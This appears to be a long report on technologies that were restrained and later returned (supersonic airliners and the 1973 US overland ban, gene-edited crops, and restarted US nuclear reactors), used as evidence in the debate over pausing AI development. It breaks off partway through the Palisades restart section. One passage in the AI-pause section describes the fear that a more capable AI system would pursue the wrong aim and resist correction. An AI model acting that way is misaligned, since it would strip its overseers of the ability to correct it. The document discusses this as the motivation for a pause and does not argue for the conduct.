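# Restrained technologies that later returned: nuclear power, supersonic airliners and gene-edited crops

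## Delay, abandonment and the argument about pausing AI

Governments, companies and professions sometimes hold back a technology that other people want and would pay for. Nuclear power, supersonic airliners and genetically modified crops are among the best-known cases. In the United States, tighter safety rules and public opposition helped make new reactors so expensive that utilities almost stopped building them, and some European countries gave up nuclear power by law. In 1973 the American government banned supersonic flight over land because of the sonic boom, the pressure jump people on the ground hear when an aircraft passes faster than sound. In the European Union, regulation and public hostility kept genetically modified crops marginal.

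These restrictions lasted for decades and are now loosening. Owners of closed American reactors are working to restart them, and the United States is easing its supersonic ban for sufficiently quiet jets. The European Union is relaxing its rules for many gene-edited plants in which breeders change the existing DNA or add genes only from plants that could crossbreed with them.

People now cite these cases in the argument about artificial intelligence. Some fear that developers will build AI systems too capable for anyone to control, and they want an AI pause, a deliberate halt or slowdown in work on the most capable systems. The argument intensified in the autumn of 2026, when employees and executives of leading technology companies warned that development was running far ahead of human control, according to The Nation's *This AI Panic Is Nothing New*. A common reply to calls for a pause is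 that nobody turns down a technology worth so much money.

Advocates of a pause cite earlier technologies that were restrained. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) listed technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value and that worries about safety or ethics had drastically slowed, including nuclear energy and genetically modified food. Aaron Thierry (2026), in a Bluesky thread, added supersonic flight, saying that Congress cut funding for an American supersonic airliner in 1971 and that the overland ban, which followed two years later, has held for 53 years. If Anyone Builds It's *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a companion page to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, says the United States was wrong to regulate its nuclear industry nearly out of existence, but still cites the episode as proof of how much regulation can restrain a technology.

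Critics reply that restraining a technology may only delay it. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare civilisation to a stream running down into a valley. People can put barriers in its path, but these "will only delay the inevitable". The three write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and their essay closes with a recruitment notice. They discount nuclear power as a precedent because a country without reactors can burn coal, oil or gas instead. They expect restraint to fail where a technology offers large, quick advantages that nothing else can match.

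Nuclear power is returning even though it had ready substitutes, which makes a halt to AI, a technology that is harder to replace, look even more fragile. In *American Nuclear Runs Through Anti-Nuke, Anti-AI Roadblocks*, Shanahan likens opposition to AI to the campaigns that halted American nuclear development, and points to the technology companies that now buy reactor output for their data centres. Supersonic flight and European crop rules could support a similar comparison.

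The two camps are closer than they sound. Barnett and colleagues allow that people may be able to delay a powerful technology, but deny that anyone can forgo it for good. Grace does not need the delay to be permanent. She objects to treating any stall that cannot last forever as "essentially zero time", because things in the real world often come down to finite quantities. The argument therefore depends largely on how long past restraint lasted and what that time was worth.

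### What counts as restraint

Restraint is a choice by a government, a firm or a profession not to develop or use a technology that others had reason to want. Failing to build something nobody has reason to want, such as Grace's example of a machine that spreads caviar on roads, is not restraint. A long standstill doesn't prove restraint either. The eleven series of performance data in AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) contain 18 plateaus, and such plateaus frequently last for decades.

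A technology is delayed when restraint on it ends and it arrives later than it otherwise would have. Measuring the delay requires guessing when the technology would have arrived without the restraint, and that guess is often the weakest part of the argument. A ban on a supersonic airliner causes no delay if airlines would not have bought the aircraft anyway.

A technology counts as abandoned if it was restrained, has not returned so far, and no one is seriously trying to bring it back. Human cloning is the usual example. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and dozens of countries later banned human reproductive cloning. Thierry points out that thirty years later there is still no credible case of a cloned human. Barnett and colleagues concede that this looks like a genuine counterexample to their thesis, but they argue that cloning would take many decades, perhaps centuries, to give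 any country a meaningful advantage, so we can learn little from a single generation of restraint.

In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Drago objects that the claim that every technology spreads eventually is unfalsifiable if it has no date attached. He is right about the logic, but nobody can show that a technology will never return, either. The definition of abandonment therefore includes the words "so far". Cloning counts as abandoned in 2026, but a serious programme to revive it would change that.

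In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas uses "restraint" only for a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely and treats delay as a separate strategy. A broader definition that includes delay suits historical cases better, because the people who impose a restriction seldom know how long it will last. An observer in 1990 could not have told whether the American supersonic ban would be temporary or permanent.

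### Bans, budgets and lost profits

A technology can stop for different reasons, and writers on both sides of the argument about pausing AI fail to distinguish them. One is a legal ban, such as the American rule against supersonic flight over land, which applies however profitable the flights would be. Another is the withdrawal of public money, as when Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner. The work then stays lawful, and anyone with enough private capital may continue it. A third is a loss of demand or profit, when customers stay away or owners cannot cover their costs.

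Bans and budget cuts are clearly restraint, because officials or legislators chose them while others still wanted the technology, whereas a commercial failure involves no such choice.

The novelist Ewan Morrison (2025) blurs the categories when he argues that societies have often restrained technologies after their release. His examples include national bans on genetically modified crops and the electric taxis that appeared in London in 1897. The taxis lasted two years, because they were expensive, broke down often and were slower than horse-drawn cabs. Electric cabs returned to London in 2019, after what Morrison calls a 122-year pause, but by his own account of the causes, nobody was exercising restraint. He also lists Concorde. The American ban limited where the aircraft could fly at full speed, which hurt its prospects, but it crossed the Atlantic until its operators retired it in 2003.

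Sorting the cases this way weakens some of the examples that both sides favour. Advocates of a pause need cases in which people held back a technology that would have been profitable, so a failed taxi company does not support their argument. Critics need cases in which a deliberate restriction was later lifted. Some of the reactor restarts do not qualify, because the owners had closed those plants "for economic reasons", according to the research firm Rhodium Group. Those restarts followed a recovery in the market and did not require lifting a ban.

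Regulation that raises costs falls somewhere between a ban and a bad market. Italy outlawed nuclear power. The United States never did, but AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* attributes a tenfold rise in construction costs to American safety oversight, and AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* treats the result as a long pause that ordinary institutions achieved. A company that cancels a plant under these conditions records a commercial loss, even though regulation is part of the cause. It seems fair to call this restraint to the extent that the rules, rather than cheap gas or weak demand for electricity, made the plant unprofitable, though nobody can separate these causes exactly.

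It is also unclear how strongly companies were tempted to build nuclear plants. Much of the benefit of replacing coal with nuclear power is better public health, and AI Impacts notes that it is hard for any particular company to capture that value. A utility shows little restraint when it forgoes a benefit it could never have charged for. AI may differ, because its developers expect to sell what they build.

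### How far a technology has come back

A restrained technology returns in three stages, and news that it "is back" may refer to any of them. The first is permission, when the rule changes, for example through a vote in parliament. The second is working hardware, when somebody builds or repairs the technology itself (for crops, the hardware is seed). The third is ordinary use, when it serves paying customers. Years can separate these stages, and some revivals never get past the first.

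| Technology | Permission | Working hardware | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A parliament repeals a ban, or a regulator licenses a reactor | A company builds or repairs the reactor | The plant sells electricity |
| Supersonic flight over land | The government lifts or loosens the ban | A manufacturer flies an airliner that meets the new rule | Passengers buy tickets |
| Gene-edited crops | The law lets breeders sell the plants without the full rules for genetically modified organisms | A breeder has seed ready for sale | Farmers grow the crop and sell the harvest |

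An earlier forecast of a "nuclear renaissance" produced few orders, all of which went badly wrong, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank. The current push has more money behind it, but Bloomberg's *A Global Nuclear Power Renaissance Isn’t Living Up to the Hype* (2026) contrasts the ambitions of governments and technology companies with an industry badly weakened by decades of stagnation. Permission to build a technology again does not restore the skills needed to build it. Morrison gives the example of NASA, which is legally free to rebuild the engines of its Saturn V moon rocket but no longer has the tooling or manufacturing capability to do so.

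Four questions make the cases comparable.

1. What exactly stopped? The American ban covered supersonic flight over land and left the oceans open. European rules held back genetically modified crops, while the relaxation now under way concerns a narrower group of gene-edited plants. A "return" may bring back only part of what went away, or something slightly different.
2. What stopped it? The answer may be a ban, a budget cut, a commercial failure or some mixture, and only deliberate choices tell us anything about restraint.
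3. What ended the stoppage? Legislators may have changed their minds, a new buyer may have turned up, or engineers may have removed the original objection. According to Thierry, the American supersonic ban is easing only for jets quiet enough to pass a noise test. A restriction that lifts because somebody solved the problem behind it has arguably done its job.
4. Which stage has the return reached? A critic who counts a changed rule as a finished comeback is claiming too much, and so is an advocate who treats a technology as stopped while companies are building it.

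### What an AI pause would be for

An AI pause is a deliberate, temporary halt or slowdown in developing the most capable AI systems. The best-known proposal is an open letter of March 2023, quoted and opposed in Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*. The signatories, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, released that month by OpenAI, for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, instead proposes that humanity not build AI that matches the smartest people in nearly every field until there is far more confidence in its safety. Who has to stop is also in dispute. In the comments on Sharpe's essay, Holly Elmore, a founder of the campaign group PauseAI, calls for a pause now,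 while the researcher Carl Shulman warns that a pause by the United States alone would shrink its lead over China and leave less slack for safety work later.

Alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Developers train modern systems on examples and feedback rather than writing out their aims line by line, and the resulting behaviour can differ from what they wanted. This mismatch may be a nuisance in a weak system, but the fear is that a system more capable than its makers would pursue the wrong aim effectively and resist correction. Advocates of a pause want the time mainly to solve this problem. In a strict version of the condition, published on Verfassungsblog, Maas asks whether the world should slow or halt AI progress until there is overwhelming evidence that someone can align the technology and keep it under control.

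The dispute raises the separate questions of whether restraint usually ends and, if it does, whether the delay is worthwhile. If most past restraint ended, that would count heavily against any plan to leave advanced AI unbuilt for ever. It would do less damage to the case for a temporary pause, provided that researchers could use the time to make progress on alignment. Barnett and colleagues think the waiting itself does harm, because it postpones medical cures and economic growth for people alive today. Nuclear power, supersonic flight and crop breeding provide evidence on both questions, since each case shows how long a restriction held and whether anyone used the years to make the technology safer, quieter or cheaper before it came back.

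## Supersonic airliners: the American ban of 1973 and its proposed repeal

Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that would cross the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound, and the Soviet Union soon began work on the Tupolev Tu-144. In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to a bigger and faster rival, the Supersonic Transport or SST, and Boeing won the contract in 1966. Because the government sponsored the work, the aircraft's future depended on votes in Congress as well as on engineering. By 1966 officials already had evidence of how people on the ground would react to the noise.

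### The boom and the Oklahoma City trial

An aircraft pushes air out of its way, and the push travels ahead of it as sound. When an aircraft flies faster than sound, the push cannot travel ahead, so the air in front does not move aside gradually. Instead, the aircraft squeezes it into shock waves, thin layers in which the pressure jumps almost instantly. Shock waves form along the whole length of the aircraft and usually merge into two before they reach the ground, one from the nose and one from the tail. People below hear these as a sonic boom.

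An aircraft produces a sonic boom for as long as it flies faster than Mach 1, the speed of sound in the air around it, and not just when it first passes that speed. The shock waves trail behind it in a widening cone and sweep a long strip of ground. William Shurcliff, a physicist who campaigned against the SST, estimated in 1970 that this strip was 40 to 60 miles wide. At that width, the boom from a 2,500-mile coast-to-coast flight would cover 100,000 to 150,000 square miles.

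Concorde's boom raised the air pressure at the ground by about 0.014 pounds per square inch, or about 0.1 percent. According to Popular Science, the boom was about 15 times stronger than the bass at a live concert and hit every wall and window of a house at once, without warning.

In the early 1960s nobody knew whether people would put up with sonic booms every day. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, tested this in Oklahoma City. For six months from February 1964, residents heard eight booms a day, starting at seven in the morning. The FAA received more than 12,000 calls, most of them complaints, and over 5,000 claims for broken windows, cracked walls and other damage. The city council asked the agency to stop the flights before the six months were over.

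A University of Chicago survey of the residents gave both sides something to quote. Nearly three-quarters said they could live with eight booms a day indefinitely, and the FAA treated this as vindication. However, the same survey showed opinion getting worse as the trial went on:

| Residents of Oklahoma City | Early in the trial | Late in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Could live with eight booms a day | 91% | 73% |
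| More than a little annoyed | 37% | 56% |

Almost four in ten believed that the booms had damaged their homes. The trend in opinion seems more informative than the final level, because the FAA wanted to learn whether people would get used to the noise. On average, they liked it less the longer they lived with it.

### How the SST lost its money

Shurcliff founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967 with a handful of friends and colleagues. He worked at a particle accelerator by day and wrote in the evenings to congressmen, aviation officials, mayors and newspaper editors. He wanted the SST programme cancelled, not made quieter. He relied on research by Bo Lundberg, a Swedish scientist who had warned that booms could affect hundreds of millions of people a day. According to Popular Science, Shurcliff argued that people would never adapt to booms because their strength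 was so unpredictable, since the weather could concentrate a shock wave and hit one house twice as hard as another nearby.

By June 1967 the league had only about 230 members, but environmental groups joined its campaign. Atmospheric scientists began to warn that exhaust from high-flying aircraft could erode the ozone layer, and economists doubted that the SST would pay for itself. Mike Monroney, an Oklahoma senator and one of aviation's strongest supporters, turned against the programme because he was angry at how the FAA had handled his constituents' damage claims.

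Congress cut off funding for the SST in 1971, ending America's attempt to build a supersonic airliner. The vote was only partly an act of restraint. Legislators who opposed the SST because of the noise or the ozone layer were giving up an aircraft that others wanted, while those who accepted the economists' argument were declining a bad investment.

### A ban with a way out

The FAA's ban, which came two years later, forbids civil aircraft to fly faster than Mach 1 in the United States without special authorisation, whether or not anyone hears a boom. *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), the FAA's proposal to repeal the ban, explains that the agency wanted to protect people from sonic booms and did not object to speed itself. The agency banned supersonic speed instead of limiting the boom because researchers could not say what level of boom was acceptable, and nobody could monitor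 or control booms well enough to enforce a limit.

The FAA also wrote in 1973 that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. It created the special authorisations partly so that a future aircraft could prove this possible. The American rule is unusual among bans because the FAA described from the start what might make it unnecessary.

The FAA has issued only four authorisations in 53 years: to Scaled Composites for SpaceShipOne in 2003, Gulfstream for a business jet in 2010, Boom Supersonic for a test aircraft in 2024 and Hermeus for an unmanned aircraft in 2026. The low number is weak evidence about demand, because an authorisation covers research and testing in a limited area and no airline could have used one to carry passengers.

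### Concorde, and why nobody replaced it

Concorde began carrying paying passengers in January 1976. It could still fly at full speed over the oceans, and it crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, roughly half the time of an ordinary jet. Only British Airways and Air France, both state-owned at the time, flew it.

People on the American coast noticed faint booms from supersonic flights that had not yet reached the country, because part of a shock wave can travel up, bend in the upper atmosphere and come down far away. In 1978 the FAA therefore banned supersonic aircraft flying to or from American airports from causing booms on American soil, even while outside the country. But it exempted the existing Concordes from the airport noise limits it set for supersonic aircraft that year. Concorde retired in 2003, and no passenger aircraft has flown faster than sound since, according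 to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026).

The ban closed the routes between American cities, which would have been an obvious market for supersonic airliners. It probably also discouraged manufacturers from designing one for ocean routes, because they could sell fewer aircraft and would have to spread the development cost over that smaller number.

The ban alone cannot explain why supersonic airliners failed. Congress cancelled the SST before the ban, partly because of doubts that it would be profitable. Concorde was free to fly the Atlantic, one of the best routes in the world for selling speed to rich passengers, but it never attracted an airline that wasn't state-owned. After 2003 a manufacturer could have offered a replacement for the same routes, but none did. *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight over the United States* (2026), by the law firm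 DLA Piper, lists limited interest from aircraft makers among the reasons earlier efforts to loosen the rules achieved little.

Fuel use must account for some of the weak demand, because an aircraft that burns more fuel per passenger needs higher fares, which fewer customers will pay. Concorde's engines had afterburners, which inject extra fuel into the exhaust for more thrust but are loud and use a lot of fuel. Fuel, fares and the size of the market are too closely connected to say precisely how much each contributed.

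The FAA must also set noise standards before it can certify any new type of aircraft, and it never settled how loud new supersonic airliners could be at take-off and landing. It proposed limits in 1990, withdrew them in 1994 for more research, and proposed others in 2020 before turning to international negotiations. The lack of standards had little to do with the sonic boom, and would have been an obstacle even for a manufacturer planning an airliner only for ocean routes.

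The ban is enough to explain why nobody flew passengers across America at supersonic speed, but high costs and a small market look like the main reasons nobody replaced Concorde over the Atlantic. The ban alone therefore probably delayed supersonic airliners by much less than 53 years. Without the ban, manufacturers might have built a successor in the 1990s, or they might have built another aircraft that only governments would buy.

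### Flying just fast enough

One way to keep a sonic boom from disturbing people below is to fly only slightly faster than sound at high altitude, so that the atmosphere bends the shock wave back up before it reaches the ground. This is called Mach cutoff.

The shock wave bends because sound travels faster in warmer air, at about 340 metres per second in the mild air near the ground and about 295 in the cold air at cruising height. As the wave descends into warmer air, its lower edge moves faster than its upper edge, and its path gradually bends towards the horizontal. If it bends far enough, the wave turns upward again.

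Suppose the air is still and the aircraft flies level at a steady speed *V*. The pattern of shock waves keeps pace with the aircraft, so it sweeps forward at *V* at every height. Where the local speed of sound is *c*, the shock wave travels downward at an angle *θ* below the horizontal, given by

cos *θ* = *c* / *V*

As the wave descends, *c* increases, the cosine gets closer to 1 and the path flattens. The path becomes level at the height where *c* equals *V*, and there the wave turns back. The largest value of *c* along the way is the 340 metres per second at the ground. The aircraft must therefore fly no faster than that, which at cruising height means a Mach number of

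340 / 295 ≈ 1.15

An aircraft at Mach 1.12 flies at 330 metres per second. Its shock wave initially descends at about 27 degrees below the horizontal and, in a standard atmosphere, bends back upward about 2.6 kilometres above sea level. At Mach 1.7 the aircraft flies at about 500 metres per second, and its shock wave hits the ground at an angle of 47 degrees.

The true limit changes with the weather. With the same air at cruising height, it would be about Mach 1.18 above ground at 30°C and Mach 1.10 above ground at minus 10°C. It is usually lower over mountains, because the air at ground level there is colder, and it also changes with the wind. An aircraft flying slightly above the limit would send a boom to the ground. An airline would need good weather data along the whole route, a model that predicts where the shock waves go, and a way to hold the aircraft below the changing limit. NASA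 has released software for predicting the shock waves' paths. According to the FAA, manufacturers say it "may be possible" to make the technique work routinely with suitable avionics.

Boom Supersonic, a company in Colorado, has shown that the technique works on a small scale. Its one-off test aircraft, the XB-1, broke the sound barrier in January 2025. On February 10 it flew supersonically under an FAA authorisation, and no boom reached the ground. NASA had achieved the same result in earlier research. The XB-1 used second-hand military engines and carried no passengers, so its flights tested the technique but provide little evidence about whether an airliner would make money.

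Flying at Mach cutoff also gives up most of a supersonic airliner's speed advantage. Boom's planned airliner, Overture, has a top cruising speed of Mach 1.7, but over land it would have to fly at about Mach 1.15, or 340 metres per second, to keep its boom off the ground. An ordinary airliner cruises at around Mach 0.85, or 250 metres per second, and at that speed takes almost four and a half hours to cover 4,000 kilometres. The same distance would take about three and a quarter hours at Mach 1.15 and about two and a quarter hours at Mach 1.7.

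### Shaping the aircraft

The alternative is to build an aircraft whose shock waves do not merge. If the waves from the nose, wings and tail are still separate when they reach the ground, people hear a softer thump, and the aircraft can fly well above the Mach cutoff limit.

NASA is testing this idea with the X-59, which Lockheed Martin built. The aircraft is about 30 metres long, and its thin nose makes up almost a third of that. Its single engine sits on top, where the body shields the ground from some of the noise. The pilot has no forward window and sees ahead through cameras and screens. The X-59 is a research aircraft and will never carry passengers.

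NASA's X-59 first flew on October 28, 2025, for 67 minutes and well below the speed of sound, and first went supersonic on June 5, 2026. By the beginning of November 2026 it had flown more than 40 times and reached Mach 1.53, according to a post quoted in *Supersonicul „silențios” al NASA traversează pentru prima dată SUA* (2026), by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

NASA's design target for the X-59 is a thump of about 75 decibels, roughly as loud as a car door closing. The News International's *NASA’s X-59 quiet supersonic jet crosses the US from California to Florida* presents this figure as already achieved in flight, but the article also says, as does Antena 3, that NASA will measure the noise on the ground later. NASA had also not begun its flights over towns, where it will ask residents what they heard and how much they minded. Those flights are the modern counterpart of the Oklahoma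 City trial, and the results should help regulators decide how loud a thump to allow.

### The proposed repeal

On June 6, 2025, before the X-59 had flown, President Trump signed Executive Order 14304, directing the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land and set a noise-based standard in its place. The agency had until December 3, 2025, according to *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The FAA missed that deadline. It announced a proposed rule on June 30, 2026, published it on July 2 and took public comments until August 17.

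The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on the sonic boom. An aircraft could fly faster than Mach 1 over the United States as long as its boom raised the pressure at the ground by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's boom raised it by about 2 pounds per square foot, some eighteen times as much. The operator would have to show the FAA that it can stay under the limit, at first mostly through test flights over microphones. It would then need no permission for individual flights or routes.

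The FAA based the number on what Mach cutoff can achieve. NASA had measured the pressure that remains at the ground when a shock wave turns back before reaching it, and found a low rumble about as loud as background street noise. The FAA combined these measurements with a 1980 government study in which researchers recorded faint booms in New England and matched them to Concorde flights using airline schedules and radar tracks. It set the limit at the level where the boom itself had disappeared and only the rumble and some unheard remnants were left. The agency says it lacked the data to determine how much boom people would tolerate.

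This choice puts the X-59's approach at a disadvantage. An aircraft that makes a soft thump would still break the rule if the thump exceeded 0.11 pounds per square foot, even if few people minded it. The FAA wants more research before it allows such thumps. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body for aviation, does not expect to finish its standard for low-boom aircraft until 2031.

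Congress is working on the same change. The Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act would require the FAA to permit supersonic flight over land if no boom reaches the ground. The House of Representatives passed it by voice vote in March 2026. *Enabling Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Senate committee was due to take it up before the end of July, and that members of Congress had proposed similar language for the annual defence bill. A statute would be harder to reverse than an FAA rule, which a later administration could rewrite without asking Congress.

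The 1973 ban was still law in the autumn of 2026. In late October, the Italian site TecnoAndroid's article *Boom Supersonic, United dubita del debutto di Overture nel 2029* (2026) still described the repeal as an FAA proposal, and no final rule has come to light since. The executive order gives the agency until June 6, 2027, to complete its permanent noise standards.

### The objections

Popular Science criticises the FAA for proposing to lift the ban before anyone has tested how communities respond to the new technology. This criticism would be decisive if the FAA were about to allow soft thumps over cities. It is weaker against the proposed limit, which is supposed to leave no recognisable boom, because the FAA does not need to know how much boom people will accept if they will not hear one.

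The evidence for the new limit is still incomplete. Aerospace America points out that the limit is based on pressure rather than loudness or annoyance. Two pulses with the same peak pressure can sound different because a sudden rise seems louder than a slow one. Faint booms that people barely notice outdoors can also make a house vibrate. The NASA tests recorded sound from individual flights, whereas the people of Oklahoma City became less tolerant over months of daily booms, and nobody has tried daily supersonic traffic under the new limit. The FAA also leaves out focus booms, the louder bursts that an aircraft can make when it accelerates past Mach 1 or turns sharply. It argues that they are brief, affect small areas and can be managed by careful flight planning, but people may live in those areas.

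The agency also consulted a narrow range of groups before the proposal. It held eight listening sessions in August 2025, all with manufacturers and trade associations, so residents had to wait for the public comment period to give their views.

The fuel objection is harder to answer. Popular Science argues that the economic and environmental costs of supersonic flight have not changed since the 1960s, even if engineers quieten the sonic boom. The Ukrainian news agency УНІАН, in *У США побудують новий "Конкорд"*, expects Boom's airliner, Overture, to use much less fuel than Concorde because it would have no afterburners. That may well be true, but the article gives no figures, and Concorde's fuel use is easy to improve on. Airlines and anyone worried about emissions will compare Overture with the ordinary jets that airlines already own. The proposed rule deals with noise and does not address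 fuel.

Airport noise is the more immediate problem for manufacturers. The proposal covers only noise from supersonic cruising, and the FAA does not expect anyone to apply to certify a supersonic airliner on that basis alone. The agency announced the rule in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming* (2026) and promised a second proposal later that year. It has some basis for a standard, because a committee of the international aviation body endorsed noise limits for take-off and landing in February 2025. If a manufacturer applied before the FAA had adopted general limits, the agency would write a rule for that aircraft.

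The FAA does not seem to expect a rush. In its economic analysis, the agency counts two manufacturers actively developing supersonic passenger aircraft and assumes that five operators will seek approval within five years. The only saving it could quantify is about $2.4 million in paperwork.

### Turbines for data centres

Boom is the company closest to producing a supersonic airliner. Its Overture is supposed to carry 60 to 80 passengers at fares similar to today's business class, and Boom reports 130 orders and pre-orders from United, American Airlines and Japan Airlines. Under these conditional agreements, the airlines have paid non-refundable deposits of undisclosed size and may buy the aircraft once it is commercially ready, according to UA.News' *United Airlines CEO doubts Overture will be ready in 2029*. Still, they signed while the ban was in force, which suggests they see some value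 in the ocean routes alone.

Rolls-Royce joined the Overture project in 2020 but left in 2022, and the other big engine makers, General Electric, Safran and Pratt & Whitney, were not interested. The XB-1 could fly on old military engines, but an airliner needs an efficient engine that regulators will certify, so Boom decided to develop its own, called Symphony.

Developing a jet engine is expensive, and the airliner will earn nothing until it enters service, so Boom plans to sell part of the engine first. The core of a jet engine compresses air, burns fuel in it and uses the hot gas to drive a turbine. In Symphony, the core will drive a large fan that pushes the aircraft forward, but on the ground it can drive an electric generator instead. Boom calls this 42-megawatt gas turbine Superpower and says it shares more than 75 percent of its parts with Symphony. The customers are AI data centres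 that cannot get enough electricity from the grid. The same shortage has led technology companies to buy nuclear power.

In *AI Needs More Power Than the Grid Can Deliver*, Boom's founder Blake Scholl recalls reading posts about AI chips sitting idle for lack of electricity. He asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who confirmed the shortage, and then found that his own engineers had already outlined a turbine based on Symphony. About three months later, Boom had a signed deal.

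Boom Supersonic (2025) announced the turbine that December, along with $300 million of new investment and a $1.25 billion order for 29 units from the data-centre builder Crusoe. Boom plans to build 25 turbines a year by 2028 and 50 by 2029. At Crusoe's price of about $43 million each, annual sales would exceed $1 billion and then $2 billion, although only the profit would be available for the airliner. The turbines would also run for thousands of hours on the ground, and Boom expects the data on wear and reliability to help it develop Symphony.

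The plan soon lost its main customer, Crusoe. On September 25, 2026, Scholl disclosed that the deal was off, and said that turbines were no longer part of Crusoe's main power supply in the near term, as Cadena 3's *Crusoe abandona un plan de $1.25B para usar turbinas Boom* reports. But New Atlas quotes Crusoe as saying it would keep using turbines, "just not Boom's". Crusoe's version fits better with the 900-megawatt data centre it is building for Microsoft with gas turbines on site. Scholl says that unnamed customers will take about 250 megawatts, or six turbines, in 2027.

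Boom fired the prototype core of its engine for the first time on November 21, 2026, on the second attempt. Scholl had put the odds of success below 50 percent. The core reached 6,500 revolutions per minute in a deliberately short run, with nearly 2,000 sensors recording. Its compressor, combustor and high-pressure turbine had never worked together before, according to AVweb's *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*. Boom expects to test a complete engine around the middle of 2027, when it also plans to deliver the first turbines. Certification of the aircraft engine comes after that.

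Boom's official target for carrying passengers on its airliner, Overture, was 2029, but the schedule is slipping. In March United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, gave Overture a 50-50 chance of ever entering commercial service, and in October he said it would not meet the 2029 target. A few days later Scholl conceded that passenger service "might be a year or two later than we hoped". In 2024 Boom finished an Overture assembly plant in North Carolina with the help of more than $50 million of public money. The plant has stood mostly idle while the company has been fitting out a turbine factory in Colorado.

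As of December 2026, supersonic flight over land has not completed the first stage of return, permission, because the government has proposed lifting the ban but has not yet done so. Two experimental aircraft have flown and one engine core has run briefly on a test stand, but nobody has built the airliner. If Scholl's revised dates hold, the first passengers will board in 2030 or 2031, probably on flights across an ocean, where the ban never applied.

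## Closed American reactors being restarted: Palisades, Three Mile Island and Duane Arnold

Between 2019 and 2022 three American companies shut nuclear reactors that still had years left on their licences. Exelon closed Unit 1 at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in September 2019. NextEra Energy closed Duane Arnold in Iowa in August 2020, and Entergy closed Palisades in Michigan in May 2022. The companies gave commercial reasons, though people who list nuclear power among the restrained technologies tend to count such closures as part of that restraint. The present owners want to run all three reactors again.

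### Cheap gas and lost contracts

Of the three plants, Three Mile Island looks most like a case of restraint, mainly because of its name. The core of Unit 2 partly melted down in 1979, and that reactor never ran again. The government kept Unit 1, a separate reactor on the same site, shut for six years after the accident, but it went back into service in 1985 and ran until 2019.

Exelon announced in 2017 that it would close Three Mile Island's Unit 1 "absent needed policy reforms". The reactor had not made a profit in five years, according to World Nuclear News' *Three Mile Island faces premature retirement*. It had also been outbid in three successive auctions held by PJM, the regional grid operator, which pays the lowest bidders to have power available. Exelon wanted Pennsylvania to pay nuclear plants for generating electricity without carbon emissions, as New York and Illinois did. The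 state legislature did not act on either of two bills, and Exelon blamed "economic challenges and market flaws" in *Three Mile Island Unit 1 To Shut Down By September 30, 2019* (2019).

Duane Arnold lost its customer when the utility Alliant Energy agreed in 2018 to pay NextEra $110 million to end its contract for the plant's electricity five years early. Radio Iowa's *Natural gas and wind power are the key factors in eventual closing* (2018) reports that the change would save the average Alliant customer $40 a year. NextEra Energy (2018) put the total saving at nearly $300 million over 21 years. In the same deal, NextEra sold Alliant the output of four wind projects. NextEra planned to close the reactor late in 2020, but that August a derecho, a long line of violent thunderstorms, knocked down the cooling towers, and the company left the reactor shut down.

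Palisades' owner, Entergy, originally wanted to close the plant in 2018. The utility Consumers Energy had a contract to buy nearly all of the plant's output until April 2022, but by 2016 it could get power more cheaply elsewhere. The trade magazine POWER reports that Consumers planned to pay Entergy $172 million to end the contract early. Michigan's utility regulator would let Consumers recover only $136.6 million of this from its customers, so Palisades stayed open until the contract ran out.

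Entergy described the closure of Palisades as the last step in its exit from merchant power, which means selling electricity at market prices instead of at regulated rates set to cover costs. The plant did not close for safety reasons; it was in the highest safety category of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, and had just run for 577 days without a break, a world record for its type.

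None of the three closures fits the definition of restraint. The owners were free to keep running their reactors and stopped because other companies sold electricity for less. Regulation may still have contributed, since safety rules raise staffing and maintenance costs, which makes it harder to compete with gas. But Exelon said eight other reactors in Pennsylvania would stay open, and they were subject to the same federal rules. Exelon's complaint was that the state would not pay extra for clean electricity, and refusing a subsidy does not stop a company from running a plant. Even the nuclear engineer Arnie Gundersen (2026), a prominent opponent of the Palisades restart, calls the plant's closure an "economic decision" in *An Open Letter to the US Congress on the Current Crisis*.

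Since there was no ban to lift, the restarts mainly show how hard it is to bring a technology back into use after a few idle years.

### The offer to Holtec

Palisades has come furthest. Its return began in 2022, when Jigar Shah, who ran the Department of Energy's loan office under President Biden, approached Kris Singh, the head of Holtec International, with an offer, according to The Nation's *Is America Headed Toward A New "Nuclear Golden Age"?* Holtec makes storage casks for nuclear waste and was buying Palisades to decommission it, which means removing the fuel, dismantling the plant and cleaning up the site. The company had never operated a reactor, and nobody in the United States had revived one due for decommissioning.

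Shah emailed Singh a list of possible subsidies in March 2022, two months before Entergy switched the reactor off. He estimated that the plant would need up to $1 billion of work. Holtec completed the purchase in late June and applied for federal money about a week later. It eventually secured three kinds of public support:

- The Department of Energy offered a $1.5 billion loan guarantee in March 2024.
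- The Department of Agriculture awarded $1.3 billion to two Midwestern power co-operatives that had agreed to buy the electricity.
- The state of Michigan gave $300 million.

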